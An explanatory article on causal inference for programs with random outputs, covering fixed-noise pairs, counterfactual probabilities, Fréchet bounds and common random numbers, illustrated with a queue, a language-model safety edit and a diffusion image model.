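# Causal claims about models with random outputs: fixed-noise pairs and output distributions

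## How random draws enter the output of a simulation, a language model and an image model

Programs that generate text or images, or that simulate a road junction or a queue, draw random numbers as they run, so two runs on the same input can give different results. This makes it harder to support a common kind of causal claim, that a change to a model changed its output.

Suppose a safety team asks a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly adding to a text) for a poison recipe and gets one. The team then edits the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, asks again, and gets a refusal. The edit may have removed the behaviour, but the refusal could also be due to chance. If the unedited model complies with this request only 30% of the time, a refusal would follow a useless edit 70% of the time.

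The 30% is made up, but real models' responses to the same prompt also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, five times each, with fresh random draws and no edits. An automated judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance. At a common sampling setting, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew responses from more than one category. Five runs are more likely to disagree than two, and some of the disagreement came from the judge, so a single before-and-after test would mislead less often than those figures suggest. Still, a useless edit tried on a few hundred prompts would seem to fix some and break others.

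### Output as a function of model, input and noise

It helps to write every such program in the same form:

Y = f(model, input, U)

Y is the output, and U is the sampling noise, meaning all the random draws that the program uses to produce Y. The model, the input and U together determine Y. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) sets up language models in this way. Comparing two models then means changing the model while keeping the prompt and the noise fixed.

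In an intervention, the experimenter changes the prompt, the weights, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes) or a partly written output to see the effect. In the formula, this changes the model or the input. It should leave U unchanged, but whether it does depends on how the experimenter handles the random numbers.

Computers mostly get those numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number, the seed. A toy generator might multiply the seed by 5, add 3, take the remainder after dividing by 16, and then repeat these steps on each result. From the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing these by 16 gives draws between 0 and 1: 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Patterns in a real generator's output are much harder to detect, but restarting it from the same seed still reproduces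 the whole stream.

A seed sets only the generator's starting state, and Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide for users of its image-generation library, warns that this state changes with every draw. If a researcher sets the seed once at the top of a script and then runs the old and new models in turn, the two models get different noise. The researcher has to reset the generator before each run, and even then the same seed does not guarantee the same output.

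### A queue

The simplest of the three generators is a single-server queue. Its random ingredients are the gaps between arrivals and the time each customer takes to serve. Sigman (2016), in *Introduction to Discrete-Event Simulation*, gives the rule that turns them into waiting times:

next customer's wait = max(0, this customer's wait + this customer's service time − gap until the next arrival)

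The program computes the random times from uniform draws, which are numbers equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If service times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.75 minutes, a draw u becomes a service time of −0.75 × ln(1 − u), so a draw of 0.5 becomes about 0.52 minutes. Here the "model" is the set of rules, including how fast the server works; the input is the starting state, usually an empty queue; and U is the list of uniform draws.

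*Simulating a Queue*, a teaching handout from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows a simulation run with six customers. If the time unit is a minute, the first customer needs 2.66 minutes of service and the second arrives 2.03 minutes after the first, so the second waits 0.63 minutes. The third waits 0.15 minutes, the fourth waits 0.90 minutes, and the other three do not wait.

The handout also reports five simulations of one queue in which the expected time per customer, including waiting and service, is 3 minutes. The five estimates range from 2.66 to 3.29 minutes. If the estimate were 3.29 before a new till was installed and 2.66 afterwards, the till could appear to have cut the average time by 19% even if it had no effect.

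### A language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature, raises e to each result, and divides each of these values by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Then it draws a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

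Take a vocabulary of just three possible first tokens for the reply to the poison request:

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorry | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| That | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the highest-scoring option has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponentials are taken, which widens the gaps between the scores. "Sure" drops from about one reply in eleven to one in sixty-three.

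One way to make the draw is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and see where a uniform draw lands. At temperature 1, "Sorry" covers the stretch up to 0.665, "That" runs from there to 0.910, and "Sure" has the rest. A draw of 0.95 therefore gives "Sure". At temperature 0.5 the boundaries sit at 0.867 and 0.984, and the same 0.95 gives "That". (Much real software uses another recipe, the Gumbel-max sampler, which produces each token with the same probability.)

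U is then the whole sequence of draws, with fresh randomness for each token. Some draws matter much more than others, and an early one can determine most of a long reply, because each token becomes part of the model's input at the next step. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models trained to forget certain facts. Once sampling produces the first token of a forgotten answer, the model assigns much higher probability to the tokens that complete it.

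### An image model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. It begins with the initial noise, an array of random numbers the size of the image or of a compressed version of it. A neural network, guided by the prompt if there is one, estimates the noise in the array, and subtracting this estimate gives a rough guess at the finished picture. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network, uses the guess to produce a slightly cleaner array and repeats the process. Early samplers could need a thousand steps, while later ones need a few dozen.

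Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write each step as a sum:

next array = a × (predicted picture) + b × (predicted noise) + σ × (fresh random noise)

The weight a grows from step to step on a fixed schedule. The weight b shrinks when σ is larger, which keeps the total noise on schedule. If σ is zero at every step, the last term is zero and the initial noise alone determines the picture. This is the DDIM sampler, named after the paper. A particular positive σ at each step gives the older DDPM sampler, which adds new noise as it goes. Both samplers use the same trained network.

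For DDIM, U is only the initial noise. For DDPM, it also includes all the later arrays, so an experimenter who fixes only the initial noise has not fixed U. Newer image models trained by a method called flow matching can also use either a deterministic sampler or a noisy one, and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes both.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that both kinds of sampler produce the same distribution of pictures in the idealised mathematics, where steps are infinitely small. In practice the results differ somewhat, and Song and colleagues got better pictures from DDIM when using few steps. The main difference between the samplers, though, is which random numbers a given picture depends on.

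The image depends strongly on the seed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes a classifier that could identify which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image with more than 99.9% accuracy. Certain seeds tended to give greyscale pictures whatever the prompt. The same study found that switching seeds partway through generation made no visible difference, and concluded that the later noise hardly matters. The support for this conclusion is weak, because the test used DDIM. According to Hugging Face's *DDIM* documentation, the setting that controls added noise defaults to zero, and at zero the second seed has no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about samplers that do add noise during generation.

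### Fixed-noise pairs and independent comparisons

A comparison has two arms, the model before the edit and the model after it. If both arms generate an output from the same U, the two outputs form a fixed-noise pair. If each arm uses its own fresh draws, the comparison is independent.

The six-customer queue illustrates the first design. Suppose the intervention is a server who works 25% faster, so each job takes 80% as long. Both runs use the same uniform draws, so the customers arrive at the same times and the same ones are easy or difficult. The second customer's wait drops from 0.63 minutes to 0.10, the third's from 0.15 to zero, and the fourth's from 0.90 to 0.42. In an independent comparison, the faster server would get six different customers, and several difficult ones in a row could make that server look slower.

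For the language model, suppose the team's edit lowers the score of "Sure" from 0 to −1. At temperature 1, this reduces the probability of "Sure" from 0.090 to 0.035, so its stretch of the line from 0 to 1 starts at 0.965 instead of 0.910. On a draw of 0.95, the unedited arm gives "Sure" and the edited arm gives "That". The edit caused this change, since nothing else differed between the arms. On a draw of 0.98, both arms give "Sure". A single fixed-noise pair can therefore show that the edit changed the output on that draw, but not how often it does so across draws.

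In a fixed-noise pair of images, both arms start from the same initial noise array and share any noise that the sampler adds later. The second arm might, for example, have one internal component of the network switched off. In an independent comparison, the second arm starts from a new array, which may change the image's layout in ways unrelated to the missing component.

The two designs differ most plainly when an edit has no effect. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who compares two language models without knowing that they are identical copies. With independent draws, one copy will sometimes answer correctly when the other does not, and the evaluator may need many responses to become confident that they are equally accurate. With shared draws, the copies give the same answer every time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sharing changes only how the outputs are paired.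 Each model still receives ordinary random draws, so it produces its outputs with the usual probabilities.

### Why greedy decoding does not settle it

Greedy decoding, usually called temperature zero, removes U by always taking the highest-scoring token, so any difference between the arms should come from the edit. However, Larsen still found that 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed category across repeated greedy runs, which he attributes to the judge's inconsistency and, probably, to rounding on graphics chips. Greedy decoding also produces only one of the model's possible replies, and someone who samples at a positive temperature may not get that reply.

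In the three-token example, an edit that raises the score of "Sure" from 0 to 1.5 increases its probability at temperature 1 from 9% to 31%, but the greedy output is "Sorry" both before and after the edit.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that greedy tests wrongly indicated success both for alignment and for unlearning (training a model to forget something). Reisizadeh and colleagues asked three edited models for the new number of a Polish bus route, 669, which the models were supposed to have forgotten. Under greedy decoding, all three produced irrelevant text, but in the worst of 64 samples at the low temperature of 0.2, all three gave the number. A model retrained without the material, the usual benchmark for real forgetting, also gave 669 in its worst sample, which weakens the example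 as evidence that the knowledge survived. The example still shows that the greedy output was a poor guide to what sampling could produce. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports the same pattern for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The greedy reply was safe, but several of the sampled replies were harmful.

Greedy results are directly relevant where the deployed system uses greedy decoding. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a hybrid that returns the greedy reply if it begins as a refusal and otherwise samples. But most open-ended text generation has long relied on sampling, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. Testers also can't always choose the decoding method. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting.

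## Four claims that "the intervention changed the output" can make

A model that samples can give many different replies to the same prompt, so "the edit changed the output" can mean several things. It may mean that harmful replies became rarer, or that one particular harmful reply would not have appeared with the edit. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the other.

Let Y0 be the unedited model's result with sampling noise U, and Y1 the edited model's result with the same U. The result can be the text itself, a severity score, or 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

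### The four quantities

The average effect is E[Y1] − E[Y0], where E means the average over all possible draws. If harm has probability 0.30 before the edit and 0.20 after it, the average effect is −0.10. The average of a difference equals the difference between the averages, so the effect is the same whether or not the arms share their noise, and we can estimate it by running each arm independently.

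The average can stay the same while the outputs change a lot. Suppose a judge scores replies for severity from 0 to 10. The unedited model always scores 2, while the edited model scores 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. Both models have a mean of 2, so the average effect is zero, but the probability of a score above 8 has risen from 0 to 0.2. Safety testers often care more about the chance of an extreme result, called a tail probability, than about the mean.

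A change in tail probability is one kind of shift between the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of each arm's outputs taken alone. Total variation distance is a more general measure: the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any single event. For the severity scores it is 1, because the unedited model always scores 2 and the edited model never does. For a yes-or-no result it equals the size of the average effect, so it is 0.10 in the harm example. Independent runs are enough to estimate it too.

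The separate output distributions of the two arms are not enough to determine the share of draws on which the result changes, P(Y1 ≠ Y0). This share depends on the joint distribution, which also includes how the two arms' outputs are paired. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) defines causation as the event Y1 ≠ Y0 and notes that the average effect alone does not support this kind of analysis.

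In the three-token model from the previous section, lowering the score of "Sure" made that token 5.5 percentage points less likely, so the total variation distance between the two first-token distributions is 0.055. On the line from 0 to 1, the edit moved the end of "That" by 0.055 and the end of "Sorry" by 0.040. Draws between the old and new boundaries give a different token, and they make up 9.5% of all draws. The share of changed draws can be larger than the total variation distance, as it is here, but never smaller, because an event that is 5.5 percentage points more likely in one arm must happen in that arm and not in the other on at least 5.5% of draws.

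The last quantity concerns whether the edited model would have produced a harmless reply from the same noise that led the unedited model to produce a particular harmful one. If the tester does not know the noise, the answer is a probability, P(Y1 = 0 | Y0 = 1). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this kind of quantity the probability of necessity. Here it is the probability that the observed harm would not have occurred without the unedited weights.

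Courts face the same distinction between general and individual claims. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs, and the court found for Pfizer. A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs two forecasts, one with it and one without it. For a woman who took it and became ill, both events are already known, and the question is whether the drug caused the illness.

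Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models. Questions about association concern patterns in data that the researcher has not interfered with. Questions about intervention ask what distribution of results follows when something is changed. Counterfactual questions ask how a past event would have gone if something had been different. The average effect and the shift between marginal distributions are interventional. The share of changed draws and the single-output question are counterfactual, because both compare Y0 with Y1 on the same noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes interventional distributions as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective.

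### What two harm rates leave open

The gap between the levels is easiest to see with a yes-or-no result. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, notes that each value of the noise must then fit one of four patterns. There is harm in both arms, harm in neither, harm only without the edit (the edit prevents it), or harm only with the edit (the edit causes it). With harm rates of 0.30 before and 0.20 after, the shares of draws must satisfy two equations:

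prevented + harm in both = 0.30

newly caused + harm in both = 0.20

The share with harm in both arms is between 0 and 0.20, the smaller of the two rates. Subtracting it from 0.30 gives a prevented share between 0.10 and 0.30, and subtracting it from 0.20 gives a newly caused share between 0 and 0.20. The prevented share is always 0.10 larger than the newly caused share.

These limits are Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If p0 and p1 are the harm rates without and with the edit, Tian and Pearl give the general form as

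max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ prevented share ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

They also prove that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow the range without information beyond the two rates.

Simple samplers can reach both ends of the range. Suppose one uniform draw between 0 and 1 decides whether a reply is harmful, and the unedited model produces harm when the draw is below 0.30. If the edited model produces harm when the draw is below 0.20, every draw that is harmful after the edit was also harmful before it. If the edited model instead produces harm when the draw is above 0.80, none of them were. Its harm rate is 0.20 in both cases. The table also includes the case where the two results are independent.

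| Share of draws | Edited model harmful below 0.20 | Independent results | Edited model harmful above 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in both arms | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Prevented by the edit | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newly caused by the edit | 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Harm in neither arm | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Result changes | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Someone investigating a harmful reply from the unedited model would divide the prevented share by 0.30 to get the probability that the edit would have prevented that reply. This probability of necessity is 1/3 in the left column, 0.80 in the middle and 1 on the right. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before holding anyone liable. The unedited weights multiply the risk by only 1.5, so the investigator's case would fail that test, even though the probability of necessity could be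 as high as 1. The test is conservative because it relies on the lower bound of that probability.

To get a single answer, people often assume monotonicity, which here means that the edit never causes harm on any draw. Under that assumption, only the left column is possible. For medical data, Oberst and Sontag describe the assumption as plausible but untestable. A software tester can check it by running both arms on the same noise and looking for new harm. But the check covers only the sampler used, and a different sampler could produce the right column instead without changing either model's harm rate.

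### Two thought experiments

Suppose an intervention only makes the program draw and discard one random number before it starts. With the toy generator from the previous section and the seed 7, the first draw the program uses would change from 0.375 to 0.0625. In the queue, the first customer's service time would drop from 0.35 to 0.05 minutes. In a language model, nearly every pair of long replies would differ. If each reply has a 0.30 probability of being harmful and the shifted draws behave like fresh ones, exactly one reply would be harmful in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.30 × 0.70).

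The model has not changed, so the average effect and the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies are both zero. The arms share a seed, but each step of the second run uses the draw that the next step used in the first. If the tester gives each step the same draw in both arms, every difference disappears. If the discarded draw counts as part of the program, the 42% figure correctly describes the program on a given stream, but it gives no reason to expect more or less harm. Changed pairs are evidence about the model only if each random draw serves the same purpose in both arms, a condition called synchronisation.

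Now suppose that the model produces harm whenever its random draw is below 0.5, and that an edit reverses the rule so that harm occurs at 0.5 and above. The harm rate is 0.5 before and after the edit, so comparing harm rates from independent samples won't detect it, however many replies the tester collects. Fixed-noise pairs detect it at once because the result changes for 100% of draws.

The edit in this example affects every draw, but people who use the model with fresh noise are exactly as likely to get a harmful reply as before. A team could publish any number of genuine examples of harmful replies that the edit turned harmless, but the edit would have turned an equal number of harmless replies harmful.

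### Whether sampling noise is a confounder

When two models are compared using independent random draws, the noise affects the outputs and differs between the arms, so a difference between a single pair of outputs may reflect the noise instead of the edit. Researchers sometimes worry that this confounds the comparison, but confounding requires a systematic link between the noise and the arm, and independent draws have no such link.

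Dawid and Musio use the standard medical example of a doctor who prefers one treatment for sicker patients, which makes its results look worse even if the two treatments are equally good. Adding more patients would not remove this bias if the doctor kept choosing treatments in the same way. Tian and Pearl define confounding as absent when the harm rate among cases that happened to be in an arm equals the rate that would result from deliberately putting cases in that arm. A program meets this condition if it gives each arm fresh draws without regard to which arm it is.

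Independent noise does make the estimate less precise. With 100 replies per arm and harm rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the standard error of the estimated difference (the typical size of its error) is about 0.06, which is large compared with a true effect of −0.10. The errors fall in both directions, and with 10,000 replies per arm the standard error drops to about 0.006. Sharing noise between the arms can also reduce the standard error.

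A single fixed-noise pair gives the effect at only one draw. In the left column of the table, the edit prevents harm at a draw of 0.25 and makes no difference at 0.5. Both findings are correct, but neither is enough to work out the average effect of −0.10. To estimate that, the tester has to average over many draws chosen at random.

Noise acts more like a confounder when each arm uses its own single seed for every prompt. If the edited arm got one of the seeds that *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found tend to produce greyscale images, the edit would seem to remove colour, and adding prompts would not correct the mistake. Picking the seeds at random would prevent bias on average across repeated experiments, but this experiment would still have only one random draw per arm.

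Choosing seeds after seeing the outputs biases the comparison. Suppose the unedited model gives harmful replies 30% of the time. A team collects seeds on which it was harmful, then tests a useless edit with fresh noise. The harm rate drops from 100% to 30% solely because of the selection. Similarly, if the team gives the edited model a second attempt whenever its first reply is harmful, a useless edit appears to cut harm from 30% to 9%.

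Fixed-noise pairs partly protect against this. If the team reruns the selected seeds with the same noise, a useless edit will correctly show no effect. A real edit that lowers the overall rate from 0.30 to 0.20 would prevent between a third and all of the selected harmful replies, depending on the joint distribution. This fraction is a fair estimate of the probability of necessity, but it greatly overstates the average effect. The test also cannot detect harm that the edit causes, because every selected seed already produced a harmful reply.

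### Whether a single draw has a counterfactual

The argument so far assumes that there is a fact about what the other arm would have produced on the same noise. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such facts exist when the outcome depends on chance. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, and that statisticians' conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that nobody can test. In a later review, Dawid and Musio concluded that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action but are needed for deciding what caused a particular outcome, where they remain partly arbitrary.

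Pearl replied by writing the outcome as y = f(x, u), where x is the treatment and u is everything else that might affect the patient's reaction. On this view, outcomes look random only because people do not know u. Pearl also argued that counterfactuals can be tested. If aspirin cured someone's headache, that person should be more likely than average to benefit from aspirin next time, and repeated trials could check this, provided the person does not change. Dawid and Senn (2023) continued the dispute in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calling a proposal by Pearl and others to base treatment decisions on counterfactuals "dangerously misguided".

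Dawid's point about observation is much weaker for sampling programs, because a tester who has recorded U can run the other arm with the same U and observe the result. Pearl's test also gives a different result here than it would with patients, because the next request to the model uses new noise. Once the tester knows the two harm rates, learning that an edit would have prevented harm on the last draw doesn't help predict the next reply to the same prompt.

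Sander Greenland in 1987, and James Robins and Greenland in 1989, wrote about stochastic counterfactuals, an alternative in which each case has a probability distribution of outcomes under each treatment instead of one fixed outcome. The average effect is easy to adapt, and *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) defines it as a difference between mean outcomes. Questions about what caused one particular outcome are harder to adapt. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that probabilities of causation need new or extended definitions, and that some frameworks no longer require a counterfactual question to have a unique answer.

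Calculating such probabilities still requires an assumption about how the outcomes in the two arms are related. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, assumes they are independent once the causal model includes all the real causes, and finds the same assumption in Dawid's 2000 article and in Robins and Greenland's reply to it. The middle column of the table corresponds to this assumption. After a harmful reply from the unedited model, the probability that the edited model would have given a harmless one is 0.80, its ordinary rate of harmless replies.

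*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) applies the idea to changed prompts and leaves changed weights for later work. To find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt with fresh noise. Beckers argues that the random-number generator is an implementation detail. If a program takes its seed from the clock, a counterfactual that holds the noise fixed may have different answers on different days, even though the day is irrelevant to the question about the model.

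Suppose adding a space to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, and the model answers yes or no with equal probability. Beckers's rule then awkwardly implies a 50% chance that the answer would have been different without the space. A fixed-noise pair gives the same answer both times, which fits better with the fact that the space did nothing. Beckers could reply that a chance process has nothing to carry over from the actual run to the imagined one, but a program can carry over its recorded draws.

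The share of changed draws and the single-output counterfactual seem to depend on both the model and its sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the exact sampling mechanism does not matter for interventional questions, but a counterfactual question has no definite answer until someone specifies the mechanism. Two models' output probabilities alone give only the Fréchet range. How to choose a mechanism for tokens is a separate problem.

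The choice can affect decisions. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. If the outcomes are independent, switching to it "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" the player with probability 5/42. Under a version of "first do no harm" that counts a death caused twice as much as a life saved, the switch scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42, or −1/21, so a player following this rule would choose the more dangerous gun.

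The same rule also fails on the harm example, where it scores the edit at +0.05 in the left column of the table, −0.02 in the middle and −0.05 on the right. Whether the team ships an edit that cuts harm by a third would therefore depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to average over the chance within each arm before comparing the arms, which favours the safer gun. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a different explanation from theirs for why the remedy works. Its own results hold for both fixed and random outcomes, and it locates the key step in the extended utility function that Gelman and Mikhaeil use.

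Gelman and Mikhaeil do not want to average over everything. They compare the guns with two snakebite antidotes. One fails for the sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails for the seventh who have a different condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes harms identifiable people, and someone might reasonably give that extra weight. In another example, a company loses the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6, or those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, but the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers, so it can make sense to treat the outcome as chance.

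Seeds are like those Social Security numbers, while prompts are more like the genetic conditions. If an edit moves harm from some seeds to others, nobody in particular is worse off. If it moves harm from questions about explosives to questions about medication, the people who ask about medication are worse off. A tester can detect the second change without counterfactuals, by using independent runs to estimate the harm rate for each type of prompt in each arm.

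## Common random numbers: when shared noise makes a comparison more precise

Independent runs are enough to estimate the average effect of an edit, but a precise estimate can take thousands of them. Engineers who simulate queues and factories often run both versions of a system with the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, describe it as the simplest and probably the most widely used way to make such comparisons more efficient. It usually makes a comparison more precise, but it can make one less precise.

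### The variance of a difference

Let X be the unedited arm's result and Y the edited arm's (Y0 and Y1 in the previous section), both of them numbers. The variance of X is its average squared distance from its mean. If x and y are the distances of X and Y from their own means, then X − Y is x − y away from its mean, and

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

Averaging each term over all possible draws gives

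Var[X − Y] = Var[X] + Var[Y] − 2Cov[X, Y]

The covariance, Cov[X, Y], is the average of xy. It is positive if the two results tend to be high on the same draws, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if the arms are independent.

Sharing noise affects the covariance between the arms but not the distribution of either arm, so the average effect, E[Y] − E[X], stays the same. With n pairs, each from a fresh draw of the noise, the estimated effect has variance Var[X − Y] / n, and its standard error is the square root of this variance. If both arms have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ (the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), the variance of the estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

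Suppose both arms produce harm about half the time, so each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A standard error of 0.02 means a variance of 0.0004, which requires these numbers of runs:

| Correlation between the arms | Variance of one difference | Runs needed per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.00 | 2,500 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.50 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 250 |

A correlation of 0.8 cuts the computing needed to estimate the difference by four-fifths, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to estimate either arm's harm rate. With 250 runs, the estimate of either rate has a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.014 for 1,250 runs. A team that also wants to know how often the edited model causes harm may still need the extra runs.

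For yes-or-no results, X − Y is 0 when the edit leaves the result alone and 1 or −1 when it changes the result. Its square is therefore 1 on exactly the draws where the result changes, which gives

Var[X − Y] = share of changed draws − (average effect)²

So a correlation of 0.8 in the table means that the result changes on 10% of draws. In the previous section's example, where the harm rate fell from 0.30 to 0.20, the share of changed draws was 0.10, 0.38 or 0.50, depending on how the sampler used its random numbers. The corresponding variances of the difference within a pair are 0.09, 0.37 and 0.49, so reaching a standard error of 0.02 requires 225, 925 or 1,225 pairs.

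### Why a shared draw does not fix the covariance

Glasserman and Yao ask whether common random numbers make the covariance positive, and whether any other method could make it larger. They argue that the second question is meaningless until someone specifies how each arm turns random numbers into results. Virtually any random object can be computed from a single uniform draw, including a pair of objects with any joint distribution. A shared draw can therefore produce every possible covariance, and in this sense they call "common random numbers" "simply too general".

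Two programs can use the same random draw and still produce independent results. For example, if the draw is 0.581934…, one program might read only the digits in odd positions, giving 0.513…, and the other only the digits in even positions, giving 0.894…. So if a research team reports only that both arms ran on the same seed, readers cannot work out the covariance.

Glasserman and Yao add that the term is too narrow, because any other method that produces the same joint distribution works just as well. For the six-customer queue with the faster server, a programmer would get the same pairs either by running the uniform draws through the service-time formula again or by multiplying the old service times by 0.8.

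### Monotonicity

Sharing helps when both arms respond to the draws in the same direction, a property called monotonicity. (The previous section used the word for a different assumption, that an edit never causes harm.) Suppose X and Y both increase with a single draw u. For any two independent draws u and u′, the larger one gives the larger X and also the larger Y, so the product

[X(u) − X(u′)] × [Y(u) − Y(u′)]

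is never negative. Its average is twice the covariance, so the covariance cannot be negative either. The result extends to any number of independent draws if both arms increase with each of them. It also holds if both arms decrease with some of the draws. In the queue, long service times lengthen the waits and long gaps between arrivals shorten them, whichever server is working.

The formula in the first section turned uniform draws into service times by inversion. A draw of 0.1 becomes the value that 10% of service times fall below, and a draw of 0.9 becomes the value that 90% fall below. When two arms use inversion on the same draw, each gets the value at the same percentile of its own distribution.

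Pairing two numerical outputs by inversion gives the largest possible covariance between them. Suppose X is 2 or 5 and Y is 1 or 4. If low is matched with low and high with high, the products add up to 2 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 22, while crossing them gives 2 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 13. Whenever a lower X is paired with a higher Y, swapping partners increases the total. The general theorem, which Glasserman and Yao take from a 1976 paper by Cambanis, Simons and Stout, also covers scores that increase with the outputs. In the harm example, inversion puts the harmful draws of both arms at the same end of the line from 0 to 1, which leads to the lowest of the three requirements, 225 pairs.

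According to Glasserman and Yao, single numbers are almost the only case where anyone knows the best pairing. A full simulation run is a long sequence of events, and even if someone found the best joint distribution for two such sequences, sampling from it might be impractical. Text raises a similar difficulty. In principle, the best way to couple two models' severity scores is to match their percentiles, but a language model generates tokens, so we can't instruct it to write a reply at the 90th percentile of severity.

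Glasserman and Yao therefore also prove a narrower result for a fixed sampler. Programmers often choose a sampler for speed or convenience, and then only have to decide which random numbers to give each arm. Suppose one arm uses the draws U1, U2, U3 and so on, and the other uses V1, V2, V3 and so on. A draw may depend only on the draw with the same number in the other arm, so U1 may be linked to V1 but not to V2. If neither arm's score ever falls when a draw rises, and some technical conditions hold, the covariance between the scores is largest when U1 = V1, U2 = V2 and so on. A different sampler might give an even larger covariance.

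Language models do not generally meet this condition. With the line method from the first section, a higher draw selects a token further along the line. The order of tokens on the line is arbitrary, so there is no reason for tokens further along to make the reply more harmful at every step. Shared noise may still help in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

Many queues meet the condition. If customers are all of one kind, are served in order of arrival and get the same draws in both arms, a faster server never makes a customer leave later, so no single fixed-noise pair can show the effect in the wrong direction. With two kinds of customer in one queue, the guarantee can fail. If customers of the first kind arrive sooner, they get ahead of customers of the second kind and delay them, so some departures move earlier and others later. Glasserman and Yao suggest looking at what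 happens when events change order. If the arms differ only in service times, the order of arrivals cannot change and the guarantee holds again.

### Continuity

Glasserman and Yao also stress continuity, which means that a small enough change to the system should produce only a small change in its output. Continuity matters most for small interventions. With independent draws, the variance of the difference stays near 2σ² however small the intervention is, so the noise swamps a small effect. With shared draws and a continuous output, the variance shrinks towards zero as the intervention gets smaller.

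How fast the variance of the difference shrinks as the intervention gets smaller depends on the output. If an intervention shortens every service time by a fraction h, each service time changes by h times its length, and the variance of the difference is proportional to h². The effect is proportional to h, so estimating it to within, say, 10% takes the same number of pairs whether h is large or small. Glasserman and Yao prove that the variance shrinks at this h² rate for many queueing measures.

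Yes-or-no results improve more slowly. Suppose that a reply is harmful when a draw is below 0.30, and that an edit lowers this threshold by h. The result changes on a fraction h of draws, so the variance is h − h². For a standard error equal to a tenth of the effect, the team needs these numbers of runs:

| Fall in the harm rate | Independent runs per arm | Shared-noise runs per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
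| 0.10 | 3,700 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 415,900 | 9,900 |

Sharing noise cuts the work by a factor of about 4 for the larger effect and 42 for the smaller one. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. The numbers of births and maternal deaths in runs with the programme were more closely correlated with those in runs without it when the programme covered 10% of cases than when it covered 90%.

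### When sharing increases the variance

In the simplest failure, X = U and Y = 1 − U, where U is a uniform draw from [0, 1]. Both results are uniform with variance 1/12, so the difference between independent runs has variance 1/6. With a shared draw, the difference is 2U − 1, which has variance 1/3. Sharing the draw doubles the variance, so the team would need twice as many runs as with independent draws for the same precision.

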